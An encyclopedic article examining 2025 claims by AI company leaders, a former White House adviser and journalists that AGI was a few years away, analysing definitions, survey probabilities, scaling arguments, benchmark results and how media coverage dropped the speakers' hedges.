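# Claims in 2025 that AGI was one to three years away, and how commentators received them

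## AGI, timelines and what was expected before 2025

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. In early 2025, the heads of several leading AI companies and a former White House adviser on AI said publicly that such a system, or something close to it, was likely within a few years. Columnists, researchers and forecasters spent much of that year arguing over whether to believe them. They disagreed partly about the evidence, but much of the dispute arose because people used "AGI" to mean different systems and took "it could happen by 2027" to mean "it will happen by 2027".

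### Definitions

The term AGI is older than the companies now trying to build it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, traces one definition to 1997 and debates about international security, when AGI meant systems that rival the human brain and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave an economic definition in its 2018 Charter, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

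That wording is hard to use in a contract. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that they would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this profit test was in addition to the Charter's test of ability. The magazine Time added that the final declaration lay within the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board, and that the company was losing billions a year and expected no profit before 2029. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased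 OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes how an independent panel of experts was given the job of verifying any declaration in October 2025, and how a new agreement in April 2026 appears to have dropped the clause.

Ben Buchanan, a former special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, defined AGI more broadly and without a financial criterion, as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who quotes this definition in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, calls it reasonable but thinks there is almost no chance that such a system will arrive within two or three years.

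Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he disliked the term and preferred "powerful AI". He meant, roughly, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can also work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Anthropic's March 2025 policy recommendations to the White House lowered the bar slightly, replacing "smarter than" with "matching or exceeding". Amodei returned to his original wording in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

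Suppose a company builds a system that does every kind of desk work slightly better than a competent employee, and three rivals are selling much the same thing six months later. The system is AGI by Buchanan's definition. It is not powerful AI by Amodei's, because a competent employee is far from the level of a Nobel laureate. Whether it meets the Charter's definition depends on what counts as economically valuable work. If that includes nursing, bricklaying and driving lorries, desk work may not be most of it. The system might not qualify under the reported contract, because competition could push prices too low for anyone to earn $100 billion from it.

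Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg around the start of 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". He had a point, since the date of AGI's arrival can move earlier or later depending on the definition. In January 2026, Willison (2026) posted a passage whose writer declared that AGI had already arrived because language models, unlike every earlier kind of AI, are general. By that definition, AGI arrived earlier than any of the forecasts in this dispute predicted.

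### How to read a timeline

A "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A careful timeline assigns probabilities across many years, and a single date is only one point from that distribution. Three common ways of choosing that date sound similar but mean quite different things.

"AGI could arrive by 2027" means only that the chance is not negligible. Someone who puts it at 3% can honestly say that, and so can someone who puts it at 60%. "There is a 10% chance by 2027" is more specific, and implies a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive by then. "My median is 2027" means a 50% chance by then, with the other 50% falling in later years, possibly much later. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive usually have a long tail into the future, which puts the single most likely year before the median. A forecaster can consistently name 2027 as the most likely year, give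 it a 15% chance, and hold a median of 2032.

A statement that powerful AI could arrive by a certain date can easily become a statement that it is expected by then, even inside one company. Amodei wrote in his essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. Five months later, Anthropic cited the same essay for the statement that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

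*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers of its time, conducted in the autumn of 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt it and to assume that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast from 1,714 answers was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

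One newspaper could have reported that AI researchers see a chance of machines surpassing humans by 2027, another that they expect it around 2047, and both would have been describing the same curve. (Time gave the 10% figure in January 2025 but wrote "most tasks" where the question had "every task". That is a large difference. "Every task" is a stiffer condition than Buchanan's definition or the Charter's.)

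The 10% figure is an average. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The figure therefore may not match any one researcher's opinion. It would be 10% if every researcher had said 10%, or if a tenth of them had been certain of 2027 and the rest had ruled it out. The individual answers varied widely.

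The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. The half of respondents who gave a probability for fixed years put the even-odds date 34 years away, while the half who gave a year for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. When the question was about full automation of every occupation instead of every task, the 10% date moved to 2037 and the 50% date to 2116, a gap that Grace and colleagues could not explain. A median that shifts by decades with the phrasing is a weak guide to any particular year. The direction of change may be more informative. The 50% date for machines doing every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward thirteen years in the one year when ChatGPT became famous.

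Low probabilities are also hard to prove wrong. In the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers together gave the same milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. The nine years ended in 2025 without such machines, but this does not count against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. One can fairly judge 10% forecasts only as a group, by checking whether about one in ten of the events happens.

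### Scaling and the case for 2027

Scaling was the main reason some people expected AGI much sooner than the surveyed researchers did. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT get their basic abilities from pre-training, in which they learn patterns from enormous amounts of text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that such models improve in a regular way as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. These findings are called "scaling laws", but as Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* explains, they are like Moore's law in that they observe a past trend and predict that it will continue.

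In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He had inside knowledge from working at OpenAI, which had fired him that April. He also had a financial interest in the argument, because he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays.

Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation, contributed about as much again. Together they increased "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He also counted "unhobbling", which meant giving a model tools, time to work through a problem and the freedom to act, so that a chatbot becomes more like a remote colleague. He argued that these gains had taken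 OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2, in 2019) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4, in 2023), and that another jump of the same size would bring them to expert level by 2027.

Aschenbrenner's inputs are fairly well supported. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms halve the computation a task needs every eight or nine months. That is 0.40 to 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, close to Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.5. Money was a harder constraint, since he thought AGI might take $1 trillion of investment a year and at least a fifth of current American electricity production. By comparison, the Stargate project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 was for $500 billion over four years.

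The weakest part of Aschenbrenner's argument is the step from inputs to abilities. His labels "preschooler" and "high-school student" are impressions based largely on exams and similar tests, and a model can do well on an exam without being able to do the job that the exam is meant to predict. Aschenbrenner also gave no probability for his date. He called it "strikingly plausible", which is an emphatic way of saying that it could happen. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) highlights a version of the claim that is narrower than most definitions of AGI, in which models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He cared about that job in particular because models that can do it could speed up the development of their successors.

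### The turn of late 2024

Five months after the essay, the gains from scaling seemed to be shrinking. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was any better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. These accounts relied largely on unnamed insiders, but Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, spoke on the record. He told the Reuters journalists Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. He had by then founded a rival company on the promise of a different approach. Hu and Tong listed some causes: developers had used up the easily accessible data, long training runs on hundreds of chips were prone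 to hardware failures, and electricity was short. Altman replied publicly that "there is no wall."

That autumn, OpenAI had released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. An ordinary language model begins its answer at once. Developers train a reasoning model further, after pre-training, so that it first works through a problem at length, trying out steps and comparing possibilities. This extra computation is called "test-time compute" because it happens while the model is in use. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, compared it to poker, where letting a program compute for 20 seconds on a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a much tidier problem than office work, so that ratio may not apply to office work. But the result showed why AI could keep improving even if pre-training plateaued, since developers had found a second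 way to use computing power.

Reasoning also mattered for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. An agent could book a trip, for example, while a chatbot would only suggest an itinerary. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot detect its own mistakes, will complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time. A model that checks its work may catch and correct some of those mistakes. In late 2024 agents were still mostly a promise, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing one, called Operator, to write code and book travel.

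The results for o3, the successor to o1, came out on 20 December 2024. It had been tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and that a model cannot solve by recalling its training data. The scores of OpenAI's earlier models had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 had scored 75.7% within the normal spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

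This was a startling jump, and ARC Prize told readers that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. However, gaining the last twelve points raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, by ARC Prize's later price estimates, while a person would solve one for about $5. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the test's public practice set, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was also a different version from the one tested.

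François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. As a practical test, he proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer think up tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

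## Laboratory leaders name dates, October 2024 to March 2025

Amodei gave a year for the arrival of powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, two months before the o3 results came out. Other company heads soon named dates. On 5 January 2025, Altman (2025) published *Reflections*, a look back at ChatGPT's first two years, and Bloomberg published a long interview with him. Time reported on both and added a prediction from Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs its rival xAI.

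At the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month, Amodei gave the Wall Street Journal an interview (quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans"*) and sat on a panel (described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). Alex Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), an interview with the Nobel laureate who runs Google's main AI laboratory, came out the same week. Amodei then wrote an essay, quoted by 404 Media, about the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February Anthropic published his statement on the Paris AI summit, and on 6 March Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. That month Hassabis spoke in London to reporters, including ITPro.

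| Speaker | Date and occasion | Words used | What was to come | By when | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024, essay by Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "could"; it might also "take much longer" |
| Altman | 5 January 2025, blog post by Altman | "confident we know how to build AGI" | AGI | No date | "as we have traditionally understood it" |
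| Altman | Same post by Altman | "may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Agents that change what companies produce | 2025 | "may" |
| Altman | 5 January, Bloomberg interview, quoted in Time | "will probably get developed during [Trump's] term" | AGI | January 2029 | "probably" |
| Musk | January, paraphrased in Time | No direct quotation | AI that outsmarts humans | 2026 | "could" |
| Amodei | January, Davos interview, quoted in Windows Central | "Better than almost all humans at almost everything" | As worded | About 2027 or somewhat later | "I don't know if it'll be 2027" |
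| Amodei | 23 January, Davos panel, quoted in PYMNTS | "we will have AI systems that are broadly better" | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | None in the quoted words |
| Hassabis | 23 January, interview with Kantrowitz | "probably three to five years away" | AGI | 2028 to 2030 | "probably" |
| Amodei | January, DeepSeek essay, quoted by 404 Media | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "most likely" |
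| Amodei | February, Paris statement, on the website of Anthropic | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people | 2030 at the latest | "possibly"; "almost certainly" |
| Anthropic | 6 March, submission by Anthropic | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI | Late 2026 at the earliest | "could"; "as soon as" |
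| Hassabis | March, London briefing, quoted by ITPro | "over the next five to ten years" | Progress towards AGI | 2030 to 2035 | "start moving towards" |

Half of these statements come from Amodei or his company, so much of the apparent industry-wide naming of dates was one man repeating his forecast. At least one of his peers, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, declined to join in. Time reported that he thought the uncertainty so high that categorical declarations felt "ungrounded", and that he gave the difficulty of robotics as one reason.

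The speakers were also predicting different things. Hassabis meant a system that had all the cognitive abilities of humans and was consistent across them. He told Kantrowitz that his own benchmark was whether a system could invent the game of Go, or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. Almost no human could do that either, so a system might be better than almost all humans at almost everything and still fail Hassabis's test. This harder standard may partly explain his later date.

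Amodei's statements vary more in strength than in date. "Could come as early as 2026" commits him to very little. "Most likely to happen in 2026-2027" is much stronger, though it may mean only that no other pair of years is likelier. The Paris statement is the boldest, despite its opening "possibly", because it nearly rules out any year after 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, Amodei gave all later years combined a 5% chance. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave those years more than a 50% chance, though for a more demanding milestone. Four months before the Paris statement, Amodei was still saying that powerful AI might take much longer.

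### Lost hedges

TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) is the clearest example of coverage that made a forecast sound more definite than it was. In consecutive sentences, Altman had written that he was confident about how to build AGI, without giving a date, and that he thought agents might join the workforce in 2025. TechRadar combined these into a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2025. It also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although Altman had described superintelligence as the aim beyond AGI. VentureBeat (2025) covered the same post and pointed out that it gave no timeline for AGI.

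ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* also made Amodei's Davos interview sound more certain than it was. Its headline said "AI smarter than humans as of 2027", above a quotation in which he did not know exactly when it would come. The change to Hassabis's March remark was subtler. He spoke of missing abilities coming to the fore and of starting to move towards AGI, which, read literally, is hardly a date for AGI. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reported this as a forecast that the first forms of AGI would emerge within five to ten years.

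Anthropic, like the reporters, dropped qualifications when it summarised its forecast. In the body of its submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The "we expect" version comes from Anthropic's web summary of that submission. The summary replaced "could" with "expect", omitted "as soon as", and narrowed the dates to "late 2026 or early 2027".

The submission was also inconsistent in its caution. A few lines into the introduction, Anthropic told the government without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". A forecaster could consistently regard late 2026 as the earliest plausible date, expect powerful AI in early 2027, and be nearly certain that it would arrive by January 2029. But that forecaster would be far more confident than someone who says only that it could happen, and an official who read only one of the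 three statements would come away with quite a different idea of Anthropic's position.

The summary's stronger wording mattered because Anthropic wanted a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It projected that training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts by then. Officials have more reason to build power stations quickly if the company expects powerful AI in early 2027 than if it only thinks that possible. The change in wording may not have been deliberate, since people who shorten a document tend to cut the qualifications first.

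On 20 January 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI had not built AGI and was not about to deploy it, and that fans should cut their expectations by "100x". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, traces the rumours to teasing posts by OpenAI staff and to a theory from the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models could now produce training data for better models, and that a successor might soon automate AI research. VentureBeat reported that one OpenAI employee, Stephen McAleer, had posted on 3 January about missing the days "when we didn't know how to create superintelligence".

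Altman's correction is compatible with *Reflections*, since knowing how to build something is different from having built it. A post by his colleague Noam Brown is harder to reconcile with *Reflections*. According to Nolan, Brown wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". If those problems remained, "we know how to build AGI" can mean at most that OpenAI thought it knew which direction to go in.

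In the Bloomberg interview, Altman forecast that AGI would probably arrive by January 2029. He also said that OpenAI measured progress on a scale of five levels, and that you could find people who would call each one AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes this remark as part of Altman's complaint that the term had become sloppy, and as a case for using the levels instead. But if any of five quite different systems might count as AGI, his forecast is very hard to get wrong.

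### Whether anyone's date moved

An AGI timeline has shortened only if the predicted date is earlier than before. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 will say "four years" in 2023 and "two years" in 2025, while someone who says "two or three years" on both occasions has pushed the date back by two years. Either forecast can produce a headline about AGI being close.

At first sight, Amodei seems to have pushed his date back. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years, someone who talked to a model for an hour might find it much like a generally well-educated human. That meant between August 2025 and August 2026. At Davos in January 2025 he again spoke of the next two or three years, which by then meant 2027 or 2028.

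However, the two forecasts had different targets. A model can converse capably for an hour and still be unable to do a week's work, let alone do it better than almost everyone. Both forecasts could therefore come true, and the second does not postpone the first. The suspicion of a postponement would be easier to dismiss if Amodei had said how far apart he thought the two levels were.

Over the shorter period he held his date. According to Windows Central, he had already named 2026 or 2027 during 2024, and he was still naming those years in February 2025. His confidence is what changed. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had been unsure whether AI could surpass humans and still was, but that the uncertainty was now "greatly reduced", a remark quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. On the panel he dated the change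 to the previous three to six months, PYMNTS reported. (The early end of his range did slip eventually. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might arrive in as little as one to two years, as Fortune (2026) reported, which made 2027 the earliest date rather than 2026.)

In the Bloomberg interview, Altman admitted that he had once picked 2025 for AGI, ten years after OpenAI's founding, and that the choice was "totally random". His new date could be as late as January 2029, up to four years after that guess, yet he sounded surer of it. The columnist Parmy Olson argued in NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025) that his candour about the old guess made an equally speculative new one sound more credible. She has a point, since he gave no better grounds for the second date than for the first. The public results for o3 cannot explain his greater confidence because, as VentureBeat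 noted, Bloomberg held the interview before OpenAI announced the model, although Altman may well have known what was coming.

He had also written in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then would end in early 2030 and three thousand in late 2032, which fits reasonably well with AGI before 2029. Nolan mistakenly placed the remark in the January blog post, and so reported an older forecast as new.

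In January 2025 Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away, and in March he said five to ten. The two ranges share only the year 2030. He may have grown more cautious, or he may have been speaking more loosely in London, but he did not bring his date forward. Musk's one paraphrased prediction is not enough to establish a trend, and NDTV's columnist recalls that Musk once promised self-driving taxis by 2020.

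None of the four clearly shortened his timeline between October 2024 and March 2025. Amodei became more confident in the years he had already named, and those years were closer because time had passed.

### The leaders' reasons

Amodei gave the fullest argument, which began with the scaling trends. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he recalled that he and his future co-founders had been measuring those trends at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, when a model cost between $1,000 and $10,000 to train, and had forecast that the trends would continue. That early, correct forecast is a reason to consider his later predictions, though it does not establish how far the trends will go.

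Amodei was more confident in January because of newer evidence. He said at Davos that some models were starting to be as good as PhD students in mathematics, programming and biology. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results so that it repeats whatever led to them, and Amodei told the Wall Street Journal that a model trained this way "starts to think and reflect more". The Decoder reported that he regarded reasoning as a consequence of training, not a totally new method. If he was right, reasoning, one of the abilities sceptics thought models lacked, would keep improving without any special invention.

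According to 404 Media, he estimated in the DeepSeek essay that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and said that several American companies would have both. In March Anthropic also cited two of its own products, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding tool Claude Code, as evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon.

Amodei's argument leaves a gap between PhD-student level in three subjects and superiority at almost everything. A computer can check a calculation or run a program, which makes it fairly easy to train a model on such work and to see whether it has improved. It's much harder to do that for managing a team or judging which research question is worth a year's work. Amodei may have been right that the same methods would carry over, but his examples came from subjects where models are easier to train and test.

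Altman offered hardly any argument. In *Reflections* he mentioned the move to "models that can do complex reasoning", but otherwise he appealed to history, saying that people had doubted OpenAI at the start and that many of them had since changed their minds. That is a reason to take the company seriously, but not a reason to expect AGI in 2029 rather than 2035.

Hassabis spoke mostly about why AGI had not arrived. He said current models lacked reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones and those into steps. He told Kantrowitz that they were excellent at some tasks but surprisingly weak at others, and still far from inventing scientific hypotheses. In March he said there was "quite a lot of research work to go", as The Decoder reported. He nevertheless estimated three to five years, and did not explain why he expected all these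 problems to be solved that soon. But his list gives people specific abilities to watch for, which Altman's confident statements did not.

Amodei and Altman both separated the arrival of AGI from its effects. Amodei expected the physical world and human bureaucracy to slow those effects, and pointed out on the Davos panel that a drug designed by AI would still need clinical trials and approval, PYMNTS reported. Time quoted Altman as saying in December 2024 that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Neither would therefore be proved wrong if the economy looked much the same in 2027. Their predictions about agents were easier to test. Altman thought agents might change what companies produced in 2025, and Amodei suspected, without promising it, that a very strong "virtual collaborator" would come that year, perhaps in the first half. It would write and test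 code, send emails, talk to colleagues and check in with its user periodically.

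## A former White House adviser and the press, March 2025

Company heads stood to gain if investors and officials believed their AGI forecasts, so the same forecast from someone outside the industry would have been more credible. On 4 March 2025, Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcaster at the New York Times, published an interview with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, whom Klein considered such an outsider.

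In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Klein reported that for a couple of months people from AI laboratories and government had been telling him, independently of one another, that AGI was about to arrive. They had once expected it to take five to ten years, or ten to fifteen, but now expected it in two to three, during Donald Trump's second term. By AGI they meant AI that can do basically anything a person does behind a computer, and do it better than most people. Klein told his listeners, "I think they're right."

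He also had evidence from his own use of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes analytical reports. He had asked it about the tension between the American constitution and today's polarised national parties. Within minutes it produced a report he rated as at least as good as the median of what his past research teams could have done in days. That is impressive, but it was one report, on a subject where readers can't easily check the analysis. Marcus quoted Colin Fraser, a tester who had tried to make o3, the model behind the tool, fail. Fraser said it "failed miserably" whenever he could verify the answer.

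### What Buchanan predicted

Buchanan was more careful than his host. He said at first that extraordinarily capable systems would come in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", and that the label AGI, which he disliked, would fit them. He based this on trend lines that had looked "very clear" to him in the White House, when he was "decidedly not in a corporate position".

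Klein asked what these systems would be capable of. Buchanan answered with the definition of AGI that Marcus thought reasonable, a system able to do almost any human cognitive task. Asked to picture the period up to about 2029, he said, "I don't know that we'll quite see that." But he did expect "something like that", a system with remarkable breadth that would in some cases exceed human ability, more or less regardless of discipline. Klein suggested that this meant systems able to replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Buchanan agreed, adding "or key parts" of such jobs.

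This is a large qualification. A solicitor whose software drafts every contract has lost a key part of the job but is still needed to talk clients out of bad deals. Buchanan thought AI might fall a little short of the definition he gave, so he did not predict AGI by early 2029 in that sense. A minute earlier he had said that the label would fit, and Klein did not ask him to reconcile the two remarks. Buchanan may have been using the term more loosely the first time.

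The headline, "The Government Knows AGI is Coming", left out the qualification and attributed the view of one former official, Buchanan, to the government. The episode's description more accurately said that he saw AGI "or something like AGI" on the horizon.

"Knows" is also a strange word because Buchanan explained in the interview why the government understood AI less well than earlier inventions. The Department of Defense had paid for nuclear weapons, early space flight, the early internet and GPS, which gave officials an understanding of each technology as it developed, but it had not paid for AI. Buchanan said the laboratories told officials, "It's coming much sooner than you think." The companies seldom lobbied him for a particular policy, apart from help getting enough electricity. The administration made the top few companies share their safety test results, so it saw some things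 that the public did not, but Buchanan never gave those results as a reason for his forecast.

### Other officials and their dates

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called two journalists with a warning three days before he left office in January 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. He gave no date for AGI, and his warning doesn't necessarily imply a short timeline. Someone could think the next few years are decisive because governments will set the rules then, even if the most powerful systems come much later.

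He was more specific that August in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, where he called transformative AI in the next couple of years a "distinct possibility" that governments had to plan for. But he did not believe it was inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 "or even 2030". He explained that some very clever people had told him it was coming fast, while others had said that several things had to happen first and might take quite a long time.

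Buchanan gave no new date when Schneider interviewed him late in 2025 for *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He saw "no signs of AI progress slowing down" and thought it might be accelerating, but he said the most important open questions included how good AI would get and when.

Neither Sullivan nor Buchanan said that AGI would arrive by 2027. Buchanan went further than Sullivan, since he thought something close to AGI was quite likely by January 2029, but Klein's other sources had given an earlier date and used a stricter standard.

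### Roose's column

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published a column on 14 March that also appeared in the Oman Observer as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. He believed that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027", and possibly in 2025.

Roose's prediction was about announcements, so a company could make it come true with a press release, and the many definitions of AGI would make such a release easy to write. He expected people to argue over whether the system was "real" AGI, but thought these arguments mostly wouldn't matter, because humans would by then be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence. Near the end of the column he went further and considered what would follow if AGI came "a decade later than I expect", in 2036 rather than 2026. He therefore expected AGI itself, not just the claim, in about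 a year.

Roose had once scoffed at the idea but changed his mind for two main reasons. The first was that the people closest to the technology were the most worried about it. When he covered social media in 2010, nobody at Twitter or Pinterest was warning that their apps could cause chaos, and Mark Zuckerberg was not testing Facebook for whether it could help someone make a bioweapon. AI companies were running such tests on their own models. Amodei had told him in February that a very large number of systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything" were a year or two away.

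The other reason was that the products had improved. On a set of very hard competition math problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9%, and o1, a reasoning model released several months later, scored 74%. Software engineers told Roose that AI now did most of their actual coding. A partner at Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, said that a quarter of its current companies used AI to write nearly all their code. These are large changes, but they are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, as with Amodei's examples in January.

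Roose also quoted Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, as saying that short timelines, meaning that AGI would probably come this decade, had become "a near-consensus". Someone who expects AGI in 2029 would agree with that view but still think Roose's date is three years too early.

### Preparing without a date

Roose's best argument was that preparation should start immediately even if AGI didn't arrive until 2036. He wrote that most of the steps he had heard recommended were worth taking anyway, such as modernising the energy supply, improving defences against hackers and speeding up the approval of drugs designed by AI.

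Roose was right about most of his list, but a forecast of AGI adds little to the case for measures that are worth taking either way. The forecast matters for measures that help only if AGI comes soon, and Roose included one of these. He wanted schools to put social and emotional development ahead of "soon-to-be-obsolete technical skills". A child who skips those skills in 2025 may badly need them if AGI doesn't arrive until 2036.

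The more a precaution costs, the more likely AGI has to be to justify it. Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs $1 million and would save $20 million if AGI arrived by 2028, but would otherwise be useless. It is worth taking if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. If it costs $15 million, the chance has to be above 75%. People who disagreed about preparing were often thinking of measures with very different costs, and could have agreed about the probability.

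Within days, Klein had to apply his forecast to the dismissal of federal employees by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which some people in Washington defended as making room for AI. On 7 March, in an interview published as Cowen (2025), *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested to Klein that layoffs were an early step in preparing for AGI. Klein disagreed. He wanted to see the AI working before the government fired people for it, because the cuts were breaking things that AI was not about to fix. This was consistent with expecting AGI in three years, since AI had not yet replaced those people. He also thought that some parts of government would need to grow. If AI produced many more promising drugs, for instance, researchers would need more laboratory animals and human volunteers to test them.

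In the interview, Klein complained to Buchanan that people told him perhaps the most transformative technology in history would arrive within two or three years, but when he asked what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". Buchanan replied that one could "draw the lines on the graph" and see something coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. He also called for "intellectual humility", which Marcus at first praised as a rebuke to Klein's certainty about dates. Klein emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about policy. The Times's edited text supports Klein's reading, since the sentence after Buchanan's call for humility is about needing to understand a policy before acting on it. A reader posted that text to the forum LessWrong in the thread *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*.

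Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who used to work for Klein, had the same complaint. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, published in Understanding AI, he wrote that lots of people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked, "But what does that mean?"

One LessWrong reader argued that the government clearly did not know that AGI was coming, because if it did, it would be nationalising the laboratories or banning their work. The reader doubted the companies' dates, but thought that anyone sensible should give superintelligence at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, and that 10% was "risk enough" for drastic action. Another reader objected that "the government" is too large and incoherent to know anything more complicated than a few headlines.

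The administration's inaction is weak evidence that it doubted AGI was near, because Buchanan gave other reasons for not acting. The administration had not expected AGI to arrive during its term. Doing anything substantial about lost jobs would have required Congress, which he said was not going to act. Like Klein, he was also dissatisfied with the standard answers, such as retraining.

The administration's boldest action, its October 2022 restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, is equally weak evidence that it believed AGI was near. Buchanan told Schneider that the policy did not need any assumption about AGI. Officials had justified it by what the chips could already do, such as modelling for nuclear weapons and code-breaking.

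Marcus disagreed about the chips. He thought that export controls and huge investments in infrastructure rested "almost entirely" on the assumptions that AGI was near and that language models would lead to it. Buchanan's account of the export controls is more convincing, since a country can want a military advantage in computing without expecting AGI. Marcus has a stronger case on infrastructure, because the power stations and data centres that companies wanted by 2027 would be much harder to justify if progress stalled.

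Marcus also objected that Klein and Buchanan had planned for a single scenario. In an hour they never mentioned the industry's long history of overpromising, or the mixed reviews of GPT-4.5, the model OpenAI had just released after more than two years of work. He wanted America to fund research into other kinds of AI as well, because it would have wasted a great deal of money if language models turned out to be the wrong approach. His proposal is cheap compared with a national building programme, and it would be worth funding even if he is wrong about when AGI will arrive.

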